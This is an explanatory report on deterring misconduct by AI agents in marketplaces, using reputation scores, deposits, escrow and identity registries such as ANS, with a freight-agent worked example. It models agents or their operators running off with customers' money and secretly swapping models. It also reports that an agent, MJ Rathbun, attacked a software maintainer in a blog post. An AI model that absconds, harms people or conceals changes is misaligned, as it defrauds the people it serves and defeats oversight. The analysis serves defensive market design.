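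The market could keep the fees or give them to charity, which removes the first of these problems, but it would still have to find a fee that suits both rich and poor players. In Friedman and Resnick's example, 10 per cent of players leave each period, so an honest player can expect to earn at most 10 in total. A fee of 1 lowers a poor player's payoff by 1 and a rich player's by only 0.01. A rich player who cheats gains 1 and has a 90 per cent chance of needing a new name. On these numbers, the fee must be at least 1/(0.9 × 0.01), or about 111, to deter the rich, but the poor will not pay more than 10, so any fee low enough to keep everyone in the market is too low to stop the rich from cheating.

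Operators of AI agents probably differ at least this much, since some are hobbyists with one agent and others are companies with thousands. Friedman and Resnick prefer a pseudonym that each person can obtain only once per market, which works without a fee.

### Earning fees or running off with the money

In Friedman and Resnick's model, all players have the same amount at stake in every deal. A successful agent, however, attracts more and larger jobs, so it has more to lose from a scandal and more to steal. Gatta and colleagues built their model around this.

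In the paper's model, an agent's reputation consists of two numbers between 0 and 1. The score, *F*, measures how good its ratings are, and the depth, *M*, measures how much recent evidence supports them. Both affect the volume of business, *v*, that customers give the agent. In the paper's numerical work, *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*, so a high score brings in less work when it is based on only a few recent jobs. An agent with a score of 0.9 gets a volume of 0.3 if its depth is 0.1, and 0.9 if its depth is 0.9.

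In each period the agent either works honestly or absconds. If it works honestly, it collects its fee and decides how much to spend on quality. If it absconds, it takes what it can of the customers' money and starts again with a poor reputation.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | Volume of business, as a share of the maximum | Varies |
| *θ* | Share of the volume that the agent can take by absconding | 0.7 |
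| *f* | Fee for honest work, as a share of the volume | 0.06 |
| *r* | Cost of re-entering the market after absconding | 0.05 |
| *v*₀ | Volume of business just after a restart | 0.01 |
| *β* | Discount factor: what 1 unit of income next period is worth today | 0.90 or 0.95 |
| *s* | Deposit, as a share of the volume | 0 at first |
| *a* | Cost per period of locking up 1 unit of deposit | 0.05 |

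(The paper writes *r* and *s* as the Greek letter kappa with a superscript R or S.)

The full model needs a computer, but Gatta and colleagues derive a formula for the case in which reputation changes very slowly. An agent that stays honest then expects about the same volume in every future period. Income of 1 in this period and every later one is worth 1/(1 − *β*) today, so honesty is worth

(*f* − *as*)*v* / (1 − *β*).

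An agent that absconds keeps *θv*, loses its deposit *sv* and pays *r* to return. With the numbers in the table, it does not pay to abscond a second time from the restart position, because the agent would gain 0.007 and pay 0.05 to come back. It works honestly from then on, so absconding is worth

(*θ* − *s*)*v* − *r* + *β*(*f* − *as*)*v*₀ / (1 − *β*).

### The freight agent's temptation

Suppose that the freight agent handles £100,000 of shippers' money per period at full capacity. It earns 6 per cent of this in fees and could run off with 70 per cent. Returning under a new name would cost £5,000, and business would start again at £1,000 per period. There is no deposit yet. The figures below are calculated from the formula.

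| Discount factor | Volume per period | Value of staying honest | Value of absconding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | £20,000 | £12,000 | £9,540 |
| 0.90 | £44,600 | £26,760 | £26,760 |
| 0.90 | £100,000 | £60,000 | £65,540 |
| 0.95 | £100,000 | £120,000 | £66,140 |

At a discount factor of 0.90, the agent stays honest until its volume reaches about 45% of the maximum, and then it absconds. At 0.95 it never absconds, because future fees are worth twice as much to it today as they are at 0.90.

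The agent turns dishonest as it becomes more successful, even though a better reputation gives it more future business to lose. At a discount factor of 0.90, each extra pound of volume adds 60p to the value of staying honest (6p per period, multiplied by 10) and 70p to the value of absconding. The £5,000 cost of re-entry outweighs the total difference when the agent is small, but not when it is large. Gatta and colleagues show that, in the slow-update case with no deposit, a better reputation makes absconding more tempting whenever *θ* is greater than *f*/(1 − *β*).

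So a marketplace that sends most of its work to the highest-rated agents may give them a reason to steal. It could instead limit how much of customers' money an agent holds at once. In the example, a cap of £44,000 would keep the agent honest without a deposit, but it would also prevent a good agent from growing.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The next table, also calculated from the formula, shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the agent to stay honest even at full volume.

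| Quantity | Starting value | Value that removes the temptation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Fee | 6% of volume | 6.6% of volume |
| Share the agent can take | 70% of volume | 64% of volume |
| Cost of re-entry | £5,000 | £10,500 |
| Deposit | None | 11% of volume |

This model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting which agents will abscond. A marketplace should not use it for prediction, because the marketplace cannot tell whether an operator's discount factor is 0.90 or 0.91. The share that an agent can take is probably the easiest quantity for a marketplace to control. If shippers pay the hauliers directly and the freight agent receives only its fee, the agent can steal very little.

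### When a cheat can keep its name

The formula assumes that an agent caught absconding has to start again from almost nothing. In some markets, it might instead keep its name and only have its score lowered. Gatta and colleagues prove that, other things being equal, absconding is then at least as attractive for an agent with an established reputation as it would be if the agent had to start again, because it keeps part of that reputation.

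The freight agent has failed in 10 of its 2,000 jobs. If it stole one very valuable load and the page counted this as one more failure, its failure rate would rise from 0.50 to 0.55 per cent, and few shippers would notice. Deterrence works only if a theft ruins the reputation of the name on the record, and a simple average over many small jobs won't do that.

Forcing an agent to restart is a weak threat if the agent can rebuild its business quickly, for example with fake reviews.

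Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model by computer, using the same fee, extractable share, re-entry cost and restart position as in the example. They measured the share of all combinations of score and depth in which absconding would pay. This share was generally smaller when a cheat had to restart than when it kept its name, and it generally shrank as the deposit grew and as the agent cared more about the future. For comparison, under the slow-update formula the share is about 48 per cent with a discount factor of 0.90 and no deposit, and zero with a discount factor of 0.95. Under that formula, an agent with a score of 0.9 and a depth of 0.1 counts as safe, since its volume is only 0.3.

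### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit is money that an agent or its operator puts up and loses after misconduct. If the discount factor is 0.90 and locking money up costs 5 per cent of the deposit per period, the formula gives a required deposit of about 11 per cent of the freight agent's volume. At full volume this is £11,000, which costs £550 per period to lock up, or about 9 per cent of the fee income. By the same formula, honesty is then worth £54,500 and absconding about £54,490.

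A deposit of £11,000 can prevent a theft of £70,000 because the agent would also lose its future fees. Without that loss, the deposit has to provide nearly all of the deterrence. Gatta and colleagues give a separate formula for an agent that compares only this period's income, and with the same numbers the required deposit is 62 per cent. Deterring an operator who intended to leave the market for good would take a deposit of about 67 per cent, because that operator would not have to pay for re-entry either.

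Operators who know they will soon leave might cheat first. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge this problem but avoid it by assuming that nobody knows in advance when they will leave. An AI operator, however, may know well ahead that it will shut an agent down, for instance because the developer has announced that it will withdraw the model. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed the histories of eBay sellers and found that those with worse reputations were more likely to leave. Sellers also received more negative feedback just before leaving than their lifetime average. Some may have been deliberately exploiting their reputation, but a seller whose business was failing for other reasons might also have given worse service, so this doesn't prove deliberate cheating.

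Deposits also cost honest agents money. If the discount factor, *β*, is 0.90, locking up £1 at a cost of 5p per period is equivalent to losing 50p today. If the cost per period of locking up each £1, *a*, is greater than 1 − *β*, holding the deposit for ever costs more than losing it once. Gatta and colleagues found that a larger deposit can then make absconding more tempting for an agent with a high volume. Within the limits they set, which include a locking cost below the fee rate, a larger deposit never makes an honest agent abscond. They suggest that it might if the locking cost consumed the whole fee, but they leave this case for later work.

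In the model, an agent that absconds always loses its deposit, but in practice a customer has to prove what happened. Suppose the freight agent loses its business after a theft, but whoever decides the case takes the deposit only half the time. Each £1 of deposit then adds an expected loss of 50p if the agent absconds, but it also costs an honest agent 50p, so a deposit of any size has almost no effect on the agent's choice. Extending the formula in this way shows that a deposit helps only if the chance of losing it after misconduct is greater than *a*/(1 − *β*).

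This need for a judge is the main disadvantage of deposits compared with entry fees. Friedman and Resnick note that a deposit requires a central authority to decide who has misbehaved, and that people on the internet often distrust such authorities. But an honest agent gets its deposit back, so a deposit can be much larger than a fee people would be willing to pay.

The deposit can still be too large for many agents. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system of rules for economies of AI agents, calculates a deposit of $376,259 for a single high-risk task. An honest agent gets this back when it finishes, and loses only what the money could have earned in the meantime. In one variant the deposit falls to about $324,000, which costs roughly $89 per day to lock up. Even so, *AgentCity* concludes that only agents with cheap capital could sensibly take such work, which mostly means those run by institutions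 or by operators with idle money. This resembles the problem with entry fees, except that here the small operators may be honest and competent but unable to raise the cash.

*AgentCity* suggests that small agents could pool their money and share the risk of losing it. Pooling makes deposits affordable but weakens them as a deterrent. If ten operators share a loss equally, the one that cheats pays only a tenth of it, unless the others watch their partners closely or can recover the money.

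*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal to limit an agent's spending according to its test results, mentions that an agent could deposit computing time instead of cash and forfeit it for breaking a contract. It also suggests having a third party hold the agent's pay in escrow until someone has checked the work. Escrow may suit the freight agent better than a deposit, because it needs no spare capital at the start and reduces what the agent can take. But the operator has to wait for its money, and someone still has to decide whether the load arrived.

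### What deposits do to the quality of honest work

Even without stealing, the freight agent could disappoint a customer by saving money on quality, such as by checking fewer hauliers, using a cheaper model or skipping a final review of the booking. Gatta and colleagues examined how much an agent would spend on quality if it always stayed honest.

Gatta and colleagues found that the best level of spending on quality never rises with the agent's score, because an agent with excellent ratings gains little extra business from improving them further. More depth either raises this spending or leaves it unchanged, because a long record makes any improvement in the score worth more. Larger deposits never increase spending on quality and may reduce it, because they make each unit of business less profitable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest deposit that prevents absconding.

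This suggests that a marketplace with safe deposits could still have mediocre service. A shipper might never lose a payment but still find that more lorries arrive late. In the model, quality affects only future ratings, so an operator that also had to pay compensation for late loads might take more care.

### Who is doing the calculating

Both models describe a party that compares what it could gain now with what it would earn later. That party can be the operator rather than the AI agent, since the operator usually collects the fees, puts up the deposit and decides whether to open a new account. The discount factor in the example is therefore the operator's. The calculation works even if the freight agent has no interest in money, as long as the operator controls what it does. Whether agents respond to penalties is a separate question.

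This calculation fails when someone other than the operator controls the agent. A thief who steals the freight agent's key can take £70,000, while the operator loses the deposit and the reputation. The thief has no future fees to give up, so no deposit from the operator will deter them, and a better reputation makes the key more worth stealing. The risk of these losses does at least give the operator a reason to protect the key.

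Neither model explains accidental harm, either. Friedman and Resnick allow for mistakes, but their rules punish a player's mistakes and cheating alike, since observers can't tell them apart. The model by Gatta and colleagues has no accidents. If the freight agent misread a date and sent fifty lorries on the wrong day, the threat of losing its reputation could have helped only by prompting the operator to take precautions beforehand, such as testing the agent or limiting how many lorries it could book at once.

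Some operators have no income to protect. As far as anyone knows, the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software maintainer in a blog post, was not charging for its work. With no fees or deposit at stake, the operator had almost nothing to lose by abandoning the name.

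## Identifying and registering agents

The fear of losing a good reputation can restrain the freight operator only if customers can link each bad job to the agent that did it, and link that agent to someone who wants to preserve its record. An identifier links the job to the agent. Linking the agent to such a person is harder, and some current registration schemes leave it optional.

One of the most developed schemes is the Agent Name Service (ANS), which ties each agent to an internet domain name, such as example.com. GoDaddy, a company that sells domain names, supplied the original code and runs a public registry. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, took on ANS as a project on 10 November 2026 (Linux Foundation, 2026). *Linux Foundation launches Agent Name Service for AI* (Sugue, 2026) lists eleven organizations that have contributed to the standard or adopted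 it, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce. The specification is still a set of drafts. *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), a draft from April, describes in detail how registration works, but the project has changed some details since.

### One registration from start to finish

Suppose the freight operator owns example.com and wants to register its agent at freight.example.com. It labels its current software version 1.0.0, and the agent's full name combines the version with the domain. The operator sends the version and domain to a registration authority, the organization that handles applications, along with a certificate request and at least one address where other software can reach the agent. It can also include optional items, such as audit reports or a legal identifier for the company.

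The registration authority first requires the operator to prove that it controls the domain by placing a code in the domain's public settings or on its web server, as website owners do when they apply for a security certificate. Passing this test proves that the applicant controlled freight.example.com at that moment, but not who the applicant is. Courtney and colleagues imagine a payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier. A fraudster who has bought a look-alike domain would pass the test for that domain, and the payment agent would see a valid certificate. *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), the original design, also required the registration authority to validate the legal entity behind the agent. The 2026 draft makes that step optional.

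The agent then receives two certificates, which are signed files that tie a name to a cryptographic key. The server certificate covers the domain, and any web browser can check it. The identity certificate covers the full name, including the version. The operator creates the private keys itself and never shares them with the registration authority. A shipper can test whether the other side holds the registered agent's private key. A thief who has copied the key would also pass this test, as would a second copy of the agent on another server, so the shipper can't use the certificate to tell one instance from another.

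The version number should alert shippers to Monday's change of model. Under the April draft, the operator must pick a new version number and register again whenever the agent's software or abilities change. But the registration authority doesn't inspect the software, so a version number shows only what the operator declared and when. If the operator swapped the model and declared nothing, the name and both certificates would stay valid. Courtney and colleagues describe such a case, in which a supplier passes a security audit and then quietly updates its model, but they leave proof of what is running to future work. When the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its plans for ANS in June, it said users could verify whether an agent's code was "authentic and unchanged", but nothing in the April draft would let them do that. An honest operator can also miss a change, because the developer may update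 a model without telling anyone.

The registration authority next enters the registration in a public log, where it can add entries but not remove them. The log's operator computes a hash of each entry, which is a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs, hashes those results in pairs, and continues until only one fingerprint, the root, remains. The operator signs and publishes the root.

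In a log of eight entries, a shipper who has the freight agent's entry needs three other fingerprints to recompute the root: one for the neighbouring entry, one for the neighbouring pair and one for the other half of the log. If the result matches the signed root, the entry is in the log and nobody has edited it. For *n* entries the shipper needs log₂ *n* fingerprints, rounded up, so a log with a billion entries requires about 30, totalling less than a kilobyte. A similar calculation shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries.

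The log is good evidence that a registration happened on a certain date, but not that what the operator wrote in the registration was true. Courtney and colleagues concede that the guarantee fails if whoever runs the log colludes with the registration authority. Their main remedy is to copy the log's root regularly to an independent ledger, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the old copies. Collusion is a practical concern because one company may do both jobs. According to GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents*, GoDaddy runs the registry, hosts the log on its own domain and signs server certificates.

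### What a shipper can check

A shipper's software can now check the freight agent before handing over a load. The April draft describes three levels of checking. At Bronze, the software checks the server certificate, as a browser would. At Silver, it also compares the certificate with a fingerprint in the domain's settings, which works only if the domain's owner has turned on signed records. At Gold, it checks the log as well. The levels describe only how much the shipper checked, so a freight agent that does its job badly can still pass at Gold.

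If the software can't reach the log, the draft allows it to fall back to Silver and record that it did so. That seems fine for a routine quote. But an attacker who could block access to the log could force the weaker check, so a shipper with a valuable load should wait until the log is reachable.

Le Fil IA's *Le standard ANS fait du nom de domaine l'identité des agents IA* (2026) describes the check set out in the current ANS documents. The software confirms that the log contains the agent's certificate, that the registration is still valid, and that the other party holds the private key. The documents do not yet cover delegation, so a haulier could confirm that it was dealing with freight.example.com without learning whether any shipper had authorized the agent to sign a £50,000 contract.

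### Upgrading and revoking

On Monday the operator registers the new model as version 1.1.0. The domain and server certificate stay the same, the agent gets a new identity certificate, and the new log entry points back to the old one. Courtney and colleagues present this as a way to preserve reputation, since a rating service that files jobs under the domain would see one history across both versions. This helps deterrence because the operator can't escape past failures by upgrading. For prediction, the service would still have to record which version did each job.

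Version numbers also don't reliably identify configurations. If the upgrade goes badly and the operator restores the old software, it must register that software under a new number, because ANS never allows a number to be reused. Versions 1.0.0 and 1.1.1 would then be the same configuration, and a record filed strictly by version would cut the restored agent off from its 2,000 jobs. If an operator changes the configuration without declaring it, one number covers two configurations. A rating service could link identical versions by storing a fingerprint of the configuration with each one, but detecting an undeclared change requires some proof of what is running.

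Sources disagree about what happens to the old version. Under the April draft, both versions stay active until the operator retires one, so a shipper would have to check which version it had reached. GoDaddy, however, says the previous certificate is revoked when the version changes.

An operator that shuts down an agent asks the registration authority to revoke the agent's registration. The authority must also revoke a registration when control of the domain changes. To detect such changes, it repeats the domain test at each renewal and upgrade, monitors the public record of who holds the domain, and checks whether a different operator has registered a version there. Outside monitors can report that an agent's live settings no longer match the log. The authority acts only after several monitors agree and it has confirmed the mismatch. It then publishes a notice so that search services stop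 listing the agent. It can reverse this step, but revocation is permanent.

Revocation also takes time to reach everyone. Le Fil IA puts the worst case at 2 hours and 10 minutes for software that checks offline. A thief with the freight agent's key could make many bookings in that time. Shippers can reduce this risk by checking online for large jobs.

A bigger gap is that the April draft doesn't include bad conduct among its grounds for revocation. It leaves audits and behavior to other services. An agent that stole a load could keep a valid registration. Its operator could also abandon that registration and register a new domain, which usually costs a few pounds a year. Within a domain it already owns, the operator can create as many names as it likes for free. ANS gives each operator a number, but only within one registration authority, so an operator that went to another authority would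 get a new one.

A marketplace might respond by pooling the records of all agents under the same parent domain. This would catch an operator that moved from freight.example.com to cargo.example.com. But it would also penalize some operators for other operators' bad records, because a hosting platform may register agents for many unrelated customers under its own domain. The April draft has an optional field for a legal identifier, which could separate those customers and link one operator's agents across different domains. But according to Le Fil IA, the project has postponed that part. So ANS currently does little to stop whitewashing, though it does a lot to stop impersonation.

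### What other proposals tie an identifier to

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and co-authors propose giving IDs to individual instances of AI systems, such as a single chat session, and attaching information about the system each instance belongs to. Aircraft IDs work similarly, since the ID of one Boeing 747 also leads to facts about other 747s. Someone investigating an accident could use the ID to find out which instance acted and whom to contact to shut it down. A chat session is too short-lived to build a reputation of its own, but its ID can show which longer record an incident should go on.

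*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) separates an agent's ID from two other tools. Certification vouches for some property of the agent, such as having passed a test, and identity binding links the agent to an existing legal identity. This is useful because a customer may need only one of these tools. A shipper asking for a free quote might want to know that the agent has passed a test but have no reason to learn who owns it.

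*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) focuses on permission. It extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another. The user's software issues one token that identifies the user, another that describes the agent, and a delegation token that sets out what the agent may do on the user's behalf. A haulier could check that a real shipper had authorized bookings of up to £5,000. This would fill the gap that ANS leaves, though the scheme depends on the haulier's system refusing anything over the limit. It also wouldn't prevent bad decisions within the limit, such as a £4,000 booking that sends a lorry to the wrong town.

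The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees the legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other legal body, and a digital version that a company can use to sign credentials. McConvey (2026), in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent*, reports on GLEIF's plan to use these credentials for agents that make payments. They would show which organization sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. The LEI stays the same when an agent's model, memory or domain changes, so it is the best identifier discussed here for deterring a company. Hobbyists, like the operator behind MJ Rathbun, are unlikely to have an LEI.

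In October 2026, Ramil and colleagues proposed a scheme with four layers: a model fingerprint, a behavior record, a key and a time-limited delegation from a human. They criticize an earlier design in which an outside issuer only vouches for the model's fingerprint, because an attacker who took over the issuer could approve a swapped model. Their scheme compares the agent's behavior with what its declared model should produce, which they argue would expose a swap without relying on any issuer. They also rule out special security hardware so that the scheme can run anywhere.

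That means relying heavily on the behavioral check, which can be slow. Suppose a swap doubled the freight agent's failure rate from 0.5 to 1 per cent. A marketplace that watched only for failures, and accepted a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, would need more than 1,500 jobs to have an 80 per cent chance of noticing the change. Richer measurements, such as response times or choice of words, might reveal a swap much sooner, but not if the new model behaves normally until a very valuable load comes along.

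Vint Cerf, who co-designed the protocol that connects the internet's networks, joined a project that rivals ANS in July 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*, describes the project's design, DNSid, as a lasting identity tied to an existing domain name and backed by cryptographic proof. Cerf sits on the advisory council of the group behind it, Innovation Labs, which belongs to a company that runs domain-name registries. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* points out the domain industry's commercial interest in these proposals. A seller of names gains little from a rule limiting each operator to one, but this is no reason to reject the proposals, since domains are cheap, familiar and work everywhere.

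| Scheme | What the identifier is tied to | After a change of model | How an operator could start again |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANS | A domain and a declared version | Same domain, new version | Register another domain |
| Chan's IDs | One instance, with information about its system | A new instance has a new ID | Start a new instance, unless the ID also names the operator |
| South's delegation | A user's permission to an agent | The user stays the same, and the agent's description should change | Act for a different user |
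| GLEIF's credentials | A registered organization | No change | Set up another company |
| Ramil's four layers | Model, behavior, key and responsible human | The key and human can stay, but the fingerprint changes | Find another human to take responsibility |
| DNSid | A domain | Same domain | Register another domain |

The ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, which tie an agent to a blockchain account, offer an even cheaper fresh start.

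### What is law and what is still a plan

Few current rules concern the identity of individual agents. The EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system. Courtney and colleagues see this requirement as a step towards compulsory agent identity, but a notice such as "you are talking to an AI" would satisfy it without identifying the particular agent. The LEI is compulsory for companies in some settings, including much securities trading in the EU, but it identifies the company that trades, not the software the company uses.

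China has required certain algorithms to be registered since 2022. Providers of recommendation services that can influence public opinion must file their name, the type of algorithm and its area of use within ten working days of launch, and must report changes within ten working days. The deadline for changes is a useful model for agents. But each filing covers a provider and its algorithm, so a thousand agents behind one service could share an entry.

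American work is at an earlier stage. Early in 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public comments on securing AI agents. In August, Fisher (2026) argued for a strong identity foundation for agents in *Back to the Future*, a post on NIST's blog. Neither the request nor the post requires anyone to register an agent.

The same month, Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, called for a common identity system for agents, people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) described the idea as a digital birth certificate. Cossa said the government had no such system across its agencies and that his office planned to begin pilots in the fall. Agencies control which software enters their networks, so they can refuse unregistered agents. An open marketplace can also refuse them, but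 nobody can do so for the whole internet.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has not adopted ANS. The April document was an individual submission that expired on 15 October 2026. Flanagan reports that agent identity came up in several sessions at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco, including a joint session of two working groups and an exploratory session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. One difficult case was an agent that creates a subagent to do part of a task. A service that receives a request from the subagent might need to know which software it is, which instance it is, or whose authority it has, but Flanagan doubts that everyone involved needs all of this.

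### Trucking firms that change their names

Governments have registered companies for much longer than anyone has registered agents, and some companies reset their identities too. American trucking firms need a federal registration number, and regulators record their inspections, violations and crashes under it. Some firms with bad records, which regulators call chameleon carriers, close down and register again as if they were new.

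The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked for chameleon carriers, firms that re-register under a new identity to escape their record, in *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). It compared new applicants' details, such as names, addresses and phone numbers, with those of firms already on file. It then selected the matches where the older firm had a motive to disappear, such as a history of safety violations. This method flagged 1,136 new applicants in 2010, up from 759 in 2005. The regulator was already vetting new bus companies and household movers for this practice, but they made up only about 2 per cent of new applicants in 2010, and nearly all the suspected chameleons carried freight.

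About 18 per cent of the applicants that GAO flagged were involved in severe crashes, compared with 6 per cent of other new applicants. A match did not prove evasion, since a firm can have honest reasons to reorganize, such as a divorce or a death in the family. The figures are shares of firms, not crashes per mile, so larger fleets could explain part of the gap. Even so, a firm's old record seems to have remained informative after its name changed, probably because the same managers, drivers and vehicles often carried on.

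An agent registry could use GAO's method by comparing bank accounts, contact details, server addresses and instructions. It should expect to miss more cases, because an agent's operator can change almost everything except perhaps where the money goes, while a trucking firm still needs somewhere to keep its vehicles. It would also find false matches, since thousands of honest agents use the same models and similar instructions.

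Suppose 1,000 agents apply to a marketplace, and 20 of them belong to operators who are hiding a bad record. A matching program flags 16 of the 20, but also flags 3 per cent of the honest applicants, or about 29. Only about a third of the flagged agents would belong to operators hiding a bad record. The marketplace should therefore use a match as a reason to ask questions or hold back payments, not to ban the agent automatically.

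The trucking figures are also a weaker guide to an agent whose operator has replaced the model as well as the name.

### Numbering the people behind companies

Australia has tried to link companies to the people who run them before anything goes wrong. Some directors there would let a company collapse with its debts unpaid and continue the same business through a new one, a practice known as phoenixing. Since November 2021, directors have had to prove who they are and obtain an identification number, which they keep for life. Most existing directors had until 30 November 2022 to apply, and new directors must apply before they take office. Each person can have only one number, however many companies they run.

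To infer that two firms were related, GAO had to rely on details that an applicant could change. With director numbers, officials can check whether the same number is linked to both companies. A director number is close to the once-only pseudonym that Friedman and Resnick preferred to entry fees.

Relying on an LEI has a limit, because the freight operator could close its company and open another, which would be a different legal entity with a different LEI. To stop this, a marketplace would have to know who controls each company and record the old company's failures against those people as well.

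Director numbers have weaknesses that agent registries would share. A director with a bad history can pay a friend to act as the official director, so the numbers are better at stopping false names than at stopping front men. The numbers also help only if someone checks them against the record of failed companies, and a foreign operator may not have a number. Requiring proof of identity from every hobbyist would also reduce their privacy.

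A marketplace could therefore ask for more proof of identity as the stakes rise. A domain may be enough for an agent that only gives quotes. If an agent holds customers' money or takes charge of their goods, the marketplace should check the legal identity of its operator and of whoever controls that operator. The marketplace doesn't have to publish those names, as long as it notices when the same person comes back.

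### Knowing who is asking

A common objection to this work is that it addresses the wrong problem. Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, grants that an identity layer will show who an agent is, but argues that this isn't enough to decide whether to give it access. An agent with a flawless registration can be incompetent, and an honest one can receive a harmful instruction from its principal.

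The ANS project accepts part of this objection. Its website, *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, says that ANS establishes identity and leaves applications to decide what another agent may do. GoDaddy, which sells the service, is less careful. It says in its FAQ that registered agents are trustworthy because they have passed a domain check, received certificates and been entered in the log. A fraudster with a domain can meet all three conditions, so the objection is fair when applied to this kind of marketing.

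The usual reply is that identity has to come first. Sugue quotes Karl Mehta, the founder of TrustModel.ai, who says that nobody can score or audit an agent without knowing exactly which agent it is. Mehta has an interest in this claim because his company attaches its own trust scores to ANS identities, but he is right about track records. If the freight agent could use a different name on every job, its 10 failures would be recorded under names that no shipper could connect.

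The reply is weaker for dealings that don't depend on a record. As Flanagan notes, a service can establish that an agent has permission to do something without knowing who gave that permission. A haulier who is paid in full in advance has little need to know which agent made the booking. But a shipper who hands over a load needs both the agent's record and the name of someone to pursue if the load disappears.

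## Collecting ratings that are hard to fake

The freight agent's page lists 10 failures in 2,000 jobs. A registry can show whose page it is, but those numbers depend on someone reporting how each job went. If the operator posed as satisfied shippers and wrote half the reports itself, the page is misleading even if the registry has securely tied it to a domain and a company.

### Turning ratings into a score

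The simplest score is the share of jobs that went well. It treats small records too generously, because a new agent with two good jobs scores 100 per cent and ranks above the freight agent's 99.5. The Beta method, which Jøsang and Ismail proposed in 2002, corrects this by starting every agent with one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad one. After *g* good and *b* bad jobs, the score is

(*g* + 1) / (*g* + *b* + 2).

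The newcomer now scores 3/4, or 75 per cent, and the freight agent scores 1,991/2,002, or 99.45 per cent. (The method takes its name from the Beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible success rate is, given the counts. The score is the average of that curve.)

Old ratings should count for less than new ones, since the agent may have changed. *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026) describes Cairn, a public rating service in which each rating's weight halves every three days. Agents can look up a website, tool or other agent before using it, and afterwards submit a rating from 0 (harmful) to 1 (flawless) with a written reason. A rating of 0.8 adds 0.8 to the good count and 0.2 to the bad one. A rater who inspected something without using it can give the rating half weight.

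Cairn also calculates a confidence level, *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the total weight of the ratings that remain. The published score mixes the Beta average with a neutral 0.5, and the average gets a larger share as confidence rises. The table applies these formulas to an agent that receives nine perfect ratings and one zero on the same day, and none afterward. The counts include the two imaginary jobs.

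| | Good | Bad | Average | Confidence | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any ratings | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| After ten ratings | 10 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Three days later | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Six days later | 3.25 | 1.25 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

One hostile rating can't do much harm under this scheme. A single zero moves an unrated agent from 0.50 to 0.46.

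The three-day half-life makes sense for web services, which break and get repaired, but it would suit the freight agent badly. If the agent does 2,000 jobs a year at a steady pace, its score at any time reflects only about 24 jobs' worth of evidence. That score would average about 0.91, compared with about 0.87 for an agent that failed ten times as often.

A short half-life also lets an agent escape a bad record without changing its name. Under the same formulas, an agent with 20 fresh ratings of zero scores 0.10. If it then takes no work for 15 days, its score rises to 0.48, almost the same as a newcomer's. A marketplace can let ordinary ratings age, but it should keep records of theft permanently.

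### Cairn against dishonest raters

Chard and colleagues tested the scoring in a simulated market, where agents repeatedly chose a partner, used it and rated it. Some agents always gave wrong answers. Others rated everyone else zero, formed cliques that praised their own members and condemned outsiders, or behaved well for a while and then turned bad.

The scores were accurate when raters told the truth. For agents that failed some of the time, the final score was within 0.017 of the true success rate on average. The system also caught 95 per cent of the agents that turned bad before the simulation ended. Those agents then lost most of their work, but as their bad ratings faded, other agents tried them again and the system had to catch them again.

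Liars did little damage while they were a minority. Once slanderers were nearly as numerous as honest raters, the system suddenly started wrongly flagging almost every honest agent. Colluding cliques also escaped detection once they were no longer a minority.

Detection also depended on how agents used the scores. Chard and colleagues measured it with an F1 score, which is 1 when a system flags every liar and nobody else. It was 1.00 when agents chose partners at random and 0.94 when they favored partners with high scores. It fell to 0.07 when they refused any partner with a score below 0.5 or a confidence below 0.2. Under that rule nobody hired the suspects, so they received no further ratings that could show which of them were liars. The rule may still protect customers, but it also shuts out honest agents that had one bad day and newcomers with no ratings. A marketplace that uses a cut-off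 should therefore send some small jobs to agents below it.

Bad reports were also harder to find than good ones. In a test on Cairn's real data, Chard and colleagues searched by task description and checked whether the tool an agent had used for that task appeared in the top five results. Tools with mostly bad reports appeared 34 per cent of the time, and other tools 72 per cent. An agent that searches by task may therefore never see the warnings about a bad tool.

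### Two limits on open rating systems

Cairn's results depend on honest raters being in the majority. If 100 honest shippers rate the freight agent, a rival needs only about 100 fake shippers to ruin its score. Two theoretical results show why this is hard to prevent in an open system. One concerns whether a system can stop people from creating fake raters, and the other whether a scoring method can make fake raters useless.

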